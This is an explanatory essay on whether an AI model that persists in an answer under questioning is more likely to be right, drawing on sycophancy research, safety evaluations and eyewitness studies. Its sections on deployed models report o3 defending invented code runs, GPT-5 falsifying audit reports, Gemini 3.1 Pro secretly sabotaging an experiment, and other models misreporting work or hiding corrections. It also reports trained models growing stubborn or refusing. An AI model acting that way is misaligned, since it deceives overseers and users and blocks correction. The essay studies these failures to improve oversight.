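Rewarding firmness makes persistence nearly worthless as evidence. The model abandons hardly any right answers, so a developer who counts only the right answers it loses will see a clear improvement. Rewarding agreement works like a harsher challenge. The model keeps few answers, and its persistence in those is better evidence that they are right, but it abandons almost two-thirds of its right answers.

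In every column, the odds of persistence are six times as high for right answers as for wrong ones. An overseer facing the firmer model could, in principle, recover the old ratio by pushing harder. The damage is more lasting if the model also learns to defend its wrong answers just as well as its right ones, because then no amount of pushing will let the overseer tell them apart.

### Training a model to look right

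In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method just described, makes a model's mistakes more convincing. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

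Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted many more of the models' mistakes. On the stories, the share of wrong answers people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from general user preferences. For programs, where the models were rewarded for passing two simple tests, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

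Before training, the story model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and it invented more plausible evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator tried. The evaluators didn't question the models, so this experiment didn't measure persistence. But a model that can argue consistently for a wrong answer is better equipped to defend it when questioned.

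Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that cast serious doubt on the story results. According to their full post on ICLR Blogposts, the code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model being trained had little chance of learning to be right. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded.

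With a newer model, full stories and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version of the experiment that used general preferences and did not rerun the human study, so they haven't shown that people would make fewer mistakes with the model trained this way. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original result is best read as an example of what happens when the judge can't check the answer, and it is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

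### Firmer answers, softer conversations

Ordinary training doesn't simply make models more stubborn. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. They measured how firmly each model held an answer by how far the answer's probability was ahead of the alternatives, and then how much of that lead a user's suggestion took away.

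The later stages of training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20, depending on the model and the questions, while accuracy mostly rose by only a few points. A suggestion placed in the question therefore changed fewer of the finished models' answers, though it often moved the probabilities at least as much as before. Yao and colleagues point out that a larger lead makes wrong answers harder to correct, as well as protecting right ones from bad advice.

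In conversation, the same training made models more likely to give up their answers when challenged. When a user objected without naming another answer, base models mostly kept their right answers, but finished models gave up more than half of the right answers they held least firmly and 6 to 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user proposed a wrong answer, finished models switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases. For several models, how firmly they had held the original answer made almost no difference. Yao and colleagues read the replies as single letters, so their results may not hold for models that reason before replying.

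Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found instead that all three base models they tested gave up most of their right answers when challenges escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. By the end of training on human or AI preferences, the share given up had fallen from 78% to 64% in OLMo 3, from 59% to 45% in Tülu 3 and from 66% to 48% in SmolLM3. Most of that drop came before the preference training, when the models learned from examples of good replies. The stronger challenges may explain much of the disagreement with Yao and colleagues, since a base model that ignores a simple objection can still follow an argument.

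Developers can't always find the cause of such changes in their data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) investigates a rise in capitulation during OLMo 3's preference training. The researchers found little sign of sycophancy in the data, most of which paired replies from a strong model with replies from a weak one. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced capitulation only slightly.

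### When training against sycophancy causes stubbornness

If developers train a model to resist users who are wrong, it may learn to resist users in general. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal tested this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They had two small models debate trivia questions, let each conversation branch in several directions, and used an answer key to score each reply by how many right answers it led to. They then used these conversations to train models in three ways: only to resist bad persuasion, only to accept good persuasion, or to balance the two.

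They then tested each model on new conversations. In half, the model had given a right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model had given a wrong answer and the other speaker argued for the right one. The lowest possible ratio again comes from counting every uncorrected wrong answer as kept.

| Model and training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Lowest possible ratio |
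|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 27.1% | 59.2% | 0.66 |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 0.65 |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 0.68 |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 1.55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 1.4 |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 1.2 |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 0.59 |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 2.6 |

Resistance training doubled the share of right answers that the smaller model kept, but it also cut corrections by two-thirds, so the lowest possible ratio hardly moved. In the larger model, it didn't protect right answers on average, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Training only for acceptance caused the opposite problem, raising the rate at which the larger model adopted misinformation on a separate test from 61% to 86%.

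Balanced training improved both kinds of response in both models. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that whether the smaller model changed its answer depended on how probable it rated that answer and the rival one. Those two probabilities predicted about 96% of its decisions, and how confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect. An overseer has some reason to trust the persistence of a model that decides this way, because answers a model rates as more probable are more often right. But as in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, mistaken models were always given the correct answer, which an overseer often can't supply.

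Later studies find the same problem with other methods. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, giving them the correct answers in the words of an unsure user. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27 to 47% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which teaches them to reason before deciding, accepted 65 to 80%.

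*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* trained four models to keep right answers under unsupported pressure. On a fact-checking test, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also used good evidence to correct its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often. Three of the four models gave in less often on every dataset, but each became worse at using evidence on three of the four datasets. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, didn't give in any less often. Training models both to resist unsupported pressure and to use good evidence failed to improve both skills in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

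The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made Llama-3.1-8B give in 42 points less often and correct more of its mistakes when it saw evidence. One likely cause of stubbornness is training data in which the user is never right. In the training pairs for *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, the user always prefers a wrong answer. A model could do well on such data by ignoring the user's opinion.

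Differences between released models fit this pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5 resisted users more, but it also accepted fewer correct suggestions. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that training against sycophancy caused this.

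### Editing the model directly

Researchers can also change a model's behavior without retraining it. In *steering*, they add a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it writes. Lee built such a pattern from the difference between cases where a model kept a right answer and cases where it abandoned one. Adding enough of it to Qwen3-4B cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to 0%. But the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy didn't change.

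An overseer who challenged only the steered model's right answers would find it perfectly steady. But its lowest possible likelihood ratio fell from 1.09 to 1.02, so its persistence went from weak evidence that it was right to almost none. Lee tried removing the part of the pattern also associated with keeping wrong answers, but caving and correction both still fell.

Steering only the answers likely to be right would avoid this problem if the model could identify them. Lee used a detector that scored 0.81 at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance). Selective steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with the 6.9 points the model would have gained with perfect knowledge of which answers were right.

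To save computing time, Lee tested steering on Qwen3-4B without letting it reason before its final answer. His other results suggest that caving and correction are less closely linked when a model can reason first, so steering might do less harm in that case. The effect also varied between models. The pattern was weak in Qwen3-8B and did no better than a random one in OLMo-2 7B. Aamir and Bin Adil planned a similar intervention but abandoned it when they couldn't find a reliable enough internal pattern for caving.

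*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports a similar side effect from removing weights that supported sycophancy. The researchers found 1,000 such weights, about one in ten million, in each of two small models and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for weights that supported learning from reliable sources, about a third were among the original 1,000. When they repeated the sycophancy search with different examples, 70 to 85% of the weights were the same, so the two behaviors seem to depend on partly overlapping sets of weights.

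### Instructions, side effects and lies

An overseer who sees a model stand by a wrong answer usually can't tell why, though the remedy depends on the cause. The model may be following an instruction to hold its position, showing a side effect of its training, or defending something it has reason to know is false.

Instructions are the easiest to test for someone who can see and change them. An evaluator can ask the same questions with and without the instruction and compare the likelihood ratios. An instruction's wording doesn't reliably predict its effect. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and its rates of caving and correction hardly changed. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, by contrast, instructions that warned models about deferring to users also made them less willing to learn from reliable sources. An ordinary user, who can't see the instructions,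 may think a model has a well-founded belief when it is only following them.

Persistence that arises as a side effect of training is harder to remove, because it affects every conversation and may be unintended. The model need not represent its answer as false. It may have become better at defending whatever it says, like a mistaken witness who has rehearsed. Evaluators can detect this by measuring the likelihood ratio again after each round of training.

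When a model is lying, reconsidering its answer reveals no mistake to correct. Suppose that 10 of the 30 wrong answers in the earlier example are lies, which the model always defends, and the other 20 are honest mistakes, of which 12 survive a challenge. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.73, or about 1.2. Lies make up a third of the wrong answers before the challenge and 45% of those that survive it, because the model abandons only honest mistakes.

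Researchers may be able to detect some lies from a model's internal activity. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that lying and agreeing with users' false claims rely on a shared circuit inside models. But a lie detector may miss wrong answers that are side effects of training. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own model, which had learned from ordinary feedback, it did little better than guessing. This may be because the model didn't recognize its mistakes, so there was no hidden knowledge to detect.

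### Rewarding verified answers

Training could also make persistence more informative. If developers challenge both right and wrong answers and reward the model only when its final answer is correct, training favors keeping right answers and replacing wrong ones. Suppose that, in the example at the start, this training multiplies the odds of keeping a right answer by 16 and divides the odds of keeping a wrong one by 16. The model would then keep 99% of its right answers and 9% of its wrong ones, giving persistence a likelihood ratio of almost 12.

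That case is optimistic because it assumes the model can tell which of its answers are wrong and find better ones. A reward can't give the model knowledge it has no way of reaching. If right and wrong answers look the same to the model, it must treat them the same way, so the ratio will stay near 1 whatever the reward.

The balanced training by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues is the best evidence for this approach. It relied on an answer key, included both kinds of challenge, and raised the lowest possible ratio from 1.4 to 2.6 in the larger model. Wen and colleagues also retrained their models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and people accepted far fewer mistakes than after training on imperfect rewards. On the story questions, more of the new model's answers were right, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure.

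Checking answers during training doesn't stop a model from repeating wrong ones if it never has to respond to a challenge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on maths problems with one attempt each. In about 70% of the problems it then failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time, despite being told to try again after each attempt. Other models showed the same tendency after this kind of training. In one, the share of attempts that produced a new answer fell from 38% to 15%.

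When Liu and colleagues instead trained the model over several attempts, its success rate over multiple attempts rose by up to 14%. The model was told "try again" after each wrong answer, and the conversation ended as soon as it was right. It could therefore learn that a challenge always means a mistake, which would mislead it when an overseer challenges a right answer. The experiment shows that training can help a model correct its mistakes, but not that it makes persistence better evidence that the model is right.

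Other results are mixed. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that multi-turn training had no obvious advantage over training on single attempts, even when the test allowed several attempts. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a model with multi-turn training fixed 41% of failed attempts to use a software tool, compared with 27% for the original model. However, a failed attempt to use a tool gives the model evidence of an error, unlike a user asking "Are you sure?"

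Yang and colleagues measured how often models gave up right answers when challenged, before and after a final round of training on verifiable tasks. The rate rose from 63.8% to 67.9% in OLMo 3 and from 45.1% to 45.7% in Tülu 3, so this training didn't make the models more likely to keep right answers. The researchers didn't report how many wrong answers the models kept, so the effect on the likelihood ratio is unknown.

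Developers who want a model's persistence to be evidence that it is right should therefore train and test it on challenges to both right and wrong answers. They can do this most easily in subjects with an answer key, such as trivia, maths and code. Overseers most need this evidence on questions without one, and none of these experiments shows that the improvement carries over to such questions.

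## Deployed models that defended false statements when questioned

In the experiments so far, researchers knew the right answers in advance. But people who use models for real work often have to ask a model what it did because they can't look it up. If the model reports that it ran the tests or checked the figures, that report may be their only evidence. Independent testers and developers have recorded how some models responded when someone doubted such a report.

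### A prime number and a laptop

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the nonprofit lab Transluce in April 2025, reports that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code in conversations where it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 said it had generated and tested one with a Python program. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying error, and when asked for the original number, it said the number was lost. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

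In the prime number conversation, o3 abandoned its answer but maintained the more serious falsehood that it had run a program. An evaluator who recorded only whether o3 kept its answer would count this as a concession.

Transluce suggested that o3's design contributed to its defense of false statements. The model reasons at length before it replies, and the system removes that reasoning from later turns. When a user asks how o3 got a number, the model no longer has its earlier reasoning, so it must either admit that or make up an explanation. A made-up explanation may be closer to a guess than a lie.

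Transluce's testers and automated agents were looking for this behavior, so their examples show that it happens and what it looks like, but not how common it is. The examples also can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, because o3 couldn't run code. All its claims to have run code were therefore false, and there were no true ones to compare them with.

### Follow-up questions in safety tests

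Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, had already made such questions part of its evaluations. *Scheming research*, its list of findings, shows that its December 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 covered "follow-up denial", in which a model denies its earlier conduct when asked about it. According to the same list, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, sometimes denied its previous actions.

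The most useful figures come from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, which covers a model released in August 2025. In each scenario of one test, the model took a measurement and had to report it to an auditor. An honest report could lead regulators to shut down the organization the model was working for. Apollo counted how often the model reported a false value and how often it defended that value during the audit. Apollo gave the model an ordinary goal in some runs and told it in others that nothing except its goal mattered.

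| Model and goal | Reported a false value | Doubled down in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| o3, ordinary goal | 0% | 0% |
| o3, strong goal | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5, ordinary goal | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-5, strong goal | 21% | 18% |
| GPT-5 "helpful-only", ordinary goal | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5 "helpful-only", strong goal | 99% | 99% |

With the strong goal, GPT-5 stuck to about 86% of its false reports (18 of every 21). Apollo doesn't say how often it stuck to honest ones, but even if it always did, it was only about 1.2 times as likely to stick to an honest report as to a false one (1 divided by 0.86). Before the audit, 79% of the reports were honest, and among those that survived it, at most 81% were. For the helpful-only version, which lacks the usual safety training, that ratio is at most about 1. In this test, then, a report that survived the auditor's questions was hardly more likely to be honest than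 any other.

When GPT-5 lied for the strong goal, it typically reasoned beforehand that the goal overrode its usual honesty. With the ordinary goal, it tended to build elaborate excuses. In one run, asked to report a refrigerator's temperature, it invented a backup refrigerator and a temperature for it. A model that has already convinced itself of such a story has an answer ready when an auditor questions it, so the auditor would have to check whether the second refrigerator exists.

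These results don't show how often GPT-5 lies to ordinary users, because Apollo built the scenario to give the model a motive. False reports became about six times as common when the goal was stated more strongly. One scenario also isn't enough to rank the models. o3 was almost perfectly honest in this one, but across 24 test environments it acted covertly in 5.1% of runs, about twice GPT-5's rate of 2.5%. The rates also depend on how testers define deception. When Apollo adopted a stricter definition in one of the environments, the rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%.

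Newer models lie less in some of these tests, which makes it harder to measure how often they persist in a lie. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, summarizes Apollo's tests. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

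When a human asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections. OpenAI doesn't say how often, but 17 falsifications would be too few for a precise estimate anyway. If Astra had stood by 9 of the 17, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 74%. For an overseer in that setting, the base rate of false labels would matter far more than the share Astra defended, since 99.8% of the runs had no false labels before anyone asked a question.

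Withholding a correction is also easy to miss because the model doesn't deny anything. An evaluator who looks only for repeated falsehoods won't record a problem.

Apollo Research puts little weight on Astra's low rates. It had three days for testing, and at one of the highest reasoning effort settings, 41% of samples of Astra's reasoning included a remark that it might be in an evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may answer follow-up questions more honestly than it would elsewhere. In the GPT-5 tests, however, Apollo found no consistent link between such remarks and deception within individual environments.

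Developers can also pressure a model to maintain a falsehood through the system prompt, which contains their standing instructions. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because, in some circumstances, it more often follows system prompt instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

### Accounts that came apart

Some models did abandon false accounts when questioned. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. The model objected to an experiment, secretly altered it so that it would have no effect, and reported that the run had completed successfully. When the fictional project leader asked whether the run had used the approved inputs and whether the summary had left out any changes, Gemini admitted what it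 had done. It later said it did so only because the questions left it no room to lie by omission.

The project leader didn't suspect anything in particular, but asked questions so specific that Gemini could not have evaded them without lying outright. "Are you sure it worked?" would have been much easier to evade, because the run had finished without errors and Gemini could have repeated its report without saying anything literally false.

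Gemini covertly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. Lynch and colleagues warn that they were searching for interesting failures and had tailored the scenario to some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They chose this transcript because it was their clearest. It shows that a specific question can succeed where a general one would probably fail, but one transcript can't show how often that happens.

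OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from real use. While working on a research draft inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When someone challenged this, the model found that its script had assigned the known answer and that the calculation it had described never produced the result.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a script it could reread, while o3 had nothing to reread because its program never existed. That may be why GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned its false account and o3 elaborated on its own, in line with the earlier finding that models correct more mistakes when they can rework the problem. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the source for the GPT-5.6 incident is an automated monitor's short summary, which omits how the person phrased the challenge.

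### From striking cases to rates

Cases like these become public because they are striking. People have little reason to write about a model that immediately admits it never ran the code, or one that truthfully says it ran the code and calmly repeats this when asked. Published cases therefore don't show how often models persist when they are right, which an overseer also needs to know. The wrongful convictions in the eyewitness research have the same limitation.

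OpenAI's *deployment simulation* method avoids part of this problem. A new model writes the final reply in each of a broad sample of past conversations, and another model labels the results. Because the conversations aren't chosen for bad behavior, the labels give an estimate of how common it is. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But when the company checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's real conversations, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so the 30% forecast deserves some caution.

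A similar simulation using 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks flagged Astra for minor misbehavior in 13.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.5%. OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical low-severity problems. Minor misreporting may therefore be fairly common in long coding tasks, even if the elaborate cover stories are rare.

These simulations stop after one new reply, so they estimate how often a model misreports its work but not how often it defends the misreport. A developer could estimate the latter by taking past conversations in which a user asked something like "Did you really run that?" and having the model answer from there. Claims about running code suit this test unusually well because a log can show whether the code ran. The developer would need to include true claims as well as false ones. Neither system card reports such a test.

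### The week GPT-4o agreed too much

In April 2025, the month of the Transluce report, OpenAI withdrew a model with the opposite fault. On April 24 and 25 it had released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. By Sunday the 27th it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

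A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the causes as the company then understood them. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations added to the effect.

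OpenAI's standard tests didn't catch the sycophancy because none of the tests required for release measured it. The scores looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI lists "validating doubts" among the update's faults, which suggests that the model would have given in easily to a user who questioned a right answer. But OpenAI did not publish how often the model gave in, and most of what it describes, such as fueling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions, has little to do with factual answers. When the model did defend an answer that week, which was probably rare, its persistence may even have been better evidence than usual that the answer was right. In the earlier calculation,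 rewarding agreement raised the likelihood ratio, though most of the right answers were lost. Nobody outside the company could have measured whether this happened in the few days available.

The episode shows how quickly an overseer's experience can go out of date. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it beforehand. Someone who had spent months learning when to trust ChatGPT's persistence was now using a different model under the same name, and a few days later was using the old one again.

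### What ordinary users object to

Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week in 2025, and many of them argued with it. These arguments would be a huge test of the model's statements if users objected to the false ones and mostly not to the true ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) offers a way to check whether they do. The study selects 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In each, the user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. An AI judge counted the user's next message as pushback if it doubted or disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on the original position.

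Users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Whether the assistant was right made less difference. Huang had another AI judge rate that, and ran the same conversations with a simulated user, played by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in place of the real one. The table shows how often each pushed back:

| | Real users, assistant right | Real users, assistant wrong | Simulated users, assistant right | Simulated users, assistant wrong |
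|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant challenged the user | 19.3% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 48.8% |
| Assistant endorsed the user | 7.2% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 58.1% |

Real users did not object to about three-quarters of the assistant's mistaken challenges and seven-eighths of its mistaken endorsements. Whichever stance the assistant took, its statements were only 1.06 times as likely to draw no objection when they were right as when they were wrong. A user's silence is therefore close to worthless as evidence that the assistant was right, and this likelihood ratio does not apply to a model's persistence. Silence may not even mean assent, because the figures cover only users who replied, and those who disagreed could have left.

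Users' objections are also weak evidence that a statement is wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 70 of 100 statements are correct. On Huang's figures, the statements that users disputed after a challenge would still be correct about 65% of the time, and those they disputed after an endorsement about 58%. Most objections would be to correct statements, so a model that gave in to all of them would lose accuracy unless it was very good at finding the correct replacement. A developer who treats users' displeasure as a sign of error will also often penalize correct answers.

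The split by correctness is the least reliable part of the study. Huang didn't plan it in advance, and it relies on AI judges that agreed only moderately with each other. When a second judge rated a smaller set of challenges, real users pushed back against 14% of the right ones and 27% of the wrong ones, which would raise the ratio for silence to about 1.17. The judge that detected pushback missed more than half of the disagreements in a public dataset, so real users probably object more often than the table shows. The conversations end in July 2025, and people may argue differently with newer models.

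Simulated users were much better fact-checkers than real users. In one conversation, a real user claimed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole because the hole evaporates first, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user, who was supposed to hold the same view, explained why it was mistaken.

Many tests of sycophancy use simulated users to save time and money. If half of the assistant's endorsements were right, 78% of the objections from GPT-6 Luna as a simulated user would target wrong ones, compared with 63% of real users' objections. A model that yielded to every objection would look too good in the simulation because most of the objections would be sound. Changing the simulator helps only partly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to the assistant's stance about as strongly as real users did, but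 like GPT-6 Luna, they objected more when they judged the assistant wrong, and they objected far more often overall. Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing in advance which right and wrong answers to challenge.

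## How well people judge answers that survive questioning

Overseers can misread persistence even when it carries information. In the earlier example of a mild challenge, persistence raised the chance that an answer was right from 70% to 78%. An overseer who becomes 95% sure the answer is right is treating a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if it were about 8. The overseer could correct this error by learning the real ratio.

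Another overseer may ask questions so weak that wrong answers survive them as often as right ones. If they were 70% sure of an answer before asking, they should still be 70% sure afterward, even if they judge the replies perfectly. They would need a better question to learn more about whether the answer is right.

In each of these failures, someone questions a wrong answer, the model sticks to it, and the person trusts it. Most experiments record what people conclude but don't measure how informative the model's replies were, so it can be hard to tell which failure occurred.

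### Jurors watching a cross-examination

In an experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979), 127 people witnessed the staged theft of a calculator and then tried to pick the thief from six photographs. The researchers cross-examined 24 witnesses who had picked the thief and 18 who had picked someone else. Mock jurors watched and decided which witnesses to believe.

Overall, the jurors couldn't tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. They scored 0.02 on d′, which measures in standard deviations how well people distinguish two groups, with 0 meaning no better than chance.

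But the style of questioning made a difference. *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022) describes the two styles that the 1979 experiment compared. Some witnesses faced open questions that gave them little chance to contradict themselves. Others faced questions designed to draw out contradictions, some of which assumed something false, such as that the thief had worn a jacket. With these questions, the jurors' d′ was 0.35, the score they would get by believing, for example, 57% of accurate witnesses and 43% of mistaken ones. With the open questions it was −0.39, so jurors believed mistaken witnesses more often than accurate ones.

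This is fairly direct evidence that weak questions can give an observer no useful information. But it comes from only 42 witnesses, and even with the tougher questions, jurors believed accurate witnesses only about 1.3 times as often as mistaken ones.

The jurors also relied on how confident a witness seemed. This accounted for half of the variation in whether they believed the witness, but it was unrelated to whether the witness was right.

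### Can cross-examination undo the effect of praise?

Jurors who rely on a witness's confidence should judge testimony better when accurate witnesses are more confident than mistaken ones. In *Post-identification feedback to eyewitnesses impairs evaluators' abilities to discriminate* (Smalarz and Wells, 2014), evaluators watched videotaped testimony from accurate and mistaken witnesses. When nobody had commented on the witnesses' choices, evaluators believed 70% of the accurate witnesses and 36% of the mistaken ones. When the experimenter had told witnesses before they testified that they had picked the right person, evaluators believed about 63% of both groups and so could no longer tell them apart.

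*Does post-identification feedback affect evaluations of eyewitness testimony and identification procedures?* (2010) had also found that evaluators rated witnesses as more accurate if they had received such praise. But evaluators in the 2014 experiment never saw anyone ask the witnesses about the remark. Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested whether a cross-examination would help.

In one experiment, 128 witnesses watched a video of a man switching bags at an airport and then picked someone from a lineup. Half picked the right man. The experimenter told half of the witnesses, "Good job! You got the guy," and said nothing to the others. A second experimenter then took their testimony on video and cross-examined them about whether anyone had commented on their choice and whether this had influenced their answers. Another 128 people each evaluated four witnesses, one for each combination of right or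 wrong choice and praise or no praise. Half of the evaluators saw the cross-examination.

| | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No praise, no cross-examination | 66% | 36% | 1.8 |
| No praise, cross-examination | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Praise, no cross-examination | 64% | 53% | 1.2 |
| Praise, cross-examination | 72% | 61% | 1.2 |

Praise again made evaluators much worse at telling the witnesses apart, and cross-examination didn't reverse this. No effect of cross-examination was statistically significant. Evaluators appeared to do better with it when witnesses had received no praise, but each percentage comes from only 64 judgments.

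Under cross-examination, all 64 witnesses who had received praise said so, and 59 eventually conceded that it might have influenced their testimony. The evaluators still believed them. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that people don't know how much such praise distorts testimony, and that evaluators may have taken the praise itself as a sign that the witness was right.

Evaluators misread the evidence they had, but the questions were also a weak test of accuracy. Nobody challenged the witnesses' memory of the man's face, where a mistaken witness might have faltered. Because 59 of 64 witnesses made the same admission, it could do little to distinguish accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. A well-informed juror could have used it to discount the confidence of every witness who had received praise, but not to work out which of them were right.

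### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let 192 people question a language model themselves. They gave each person four questions with two possible answers each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had asked the model directly beforehand, and they chose the questions so that it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

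Participants first made their own guess. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, but couldn't look anything up elsewhere. A tutorial warned them that the model was "very reluctant to contradict itself" and tended to shape later replies to fit an earlier mistake. It advised them to reset the conversation and ask again so they could compare the answers.

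Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answer every time.

The conversations did give people some information, as shown by how far they moved towards the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues measured this movement in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds that an answer is right. For a person who starts at 50%, adding 0.80 multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and takes them to 69%, while adding 1.51 multiplies the odds by about 4.5 and takes them to 82%.

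On average, participants moved towards the model's answer by 0.80 when it was wrong and by 1.51 when it was right. A person who knew only that the model was right three times in four would multiply their odds by 3 in every case, a movement of 1.10. Participants therefore moved further than this towards right answers and less far towards wrong ones, on average.

They still did worse than the model because of how many of its right answers they rejected. The approximate totals follow from the reported accuracy:

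| | Model right (576 cases) | Model wrong (192 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person sided with the model | 473 | 120 |
| Person sided against it | 103 | 72 |

People accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones, a ratio of 1.3. Of the answers they accepted, 80% were right, slightly better than the model's overall 75%. But 103 of the 175 answers they rejected were right. As with the harsh challenge in the earlier example, the questioning removed more right answers than wrong ones, so accuracy fell.

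### How people beat a wrong model

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people were right although the model's direct answer had been wrong:

- In 40 conversations, people drew contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer by combining what they had learned from different questions, or did both.
- In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation and never clearly contradicted itself, so there was no wrong answer to beat.
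- In 6, people learned nothing useful.
- In 4, they seem to have entered the opposite of the answer they meant.
- In the last two, one person had used an outside source and one already knew the answer.

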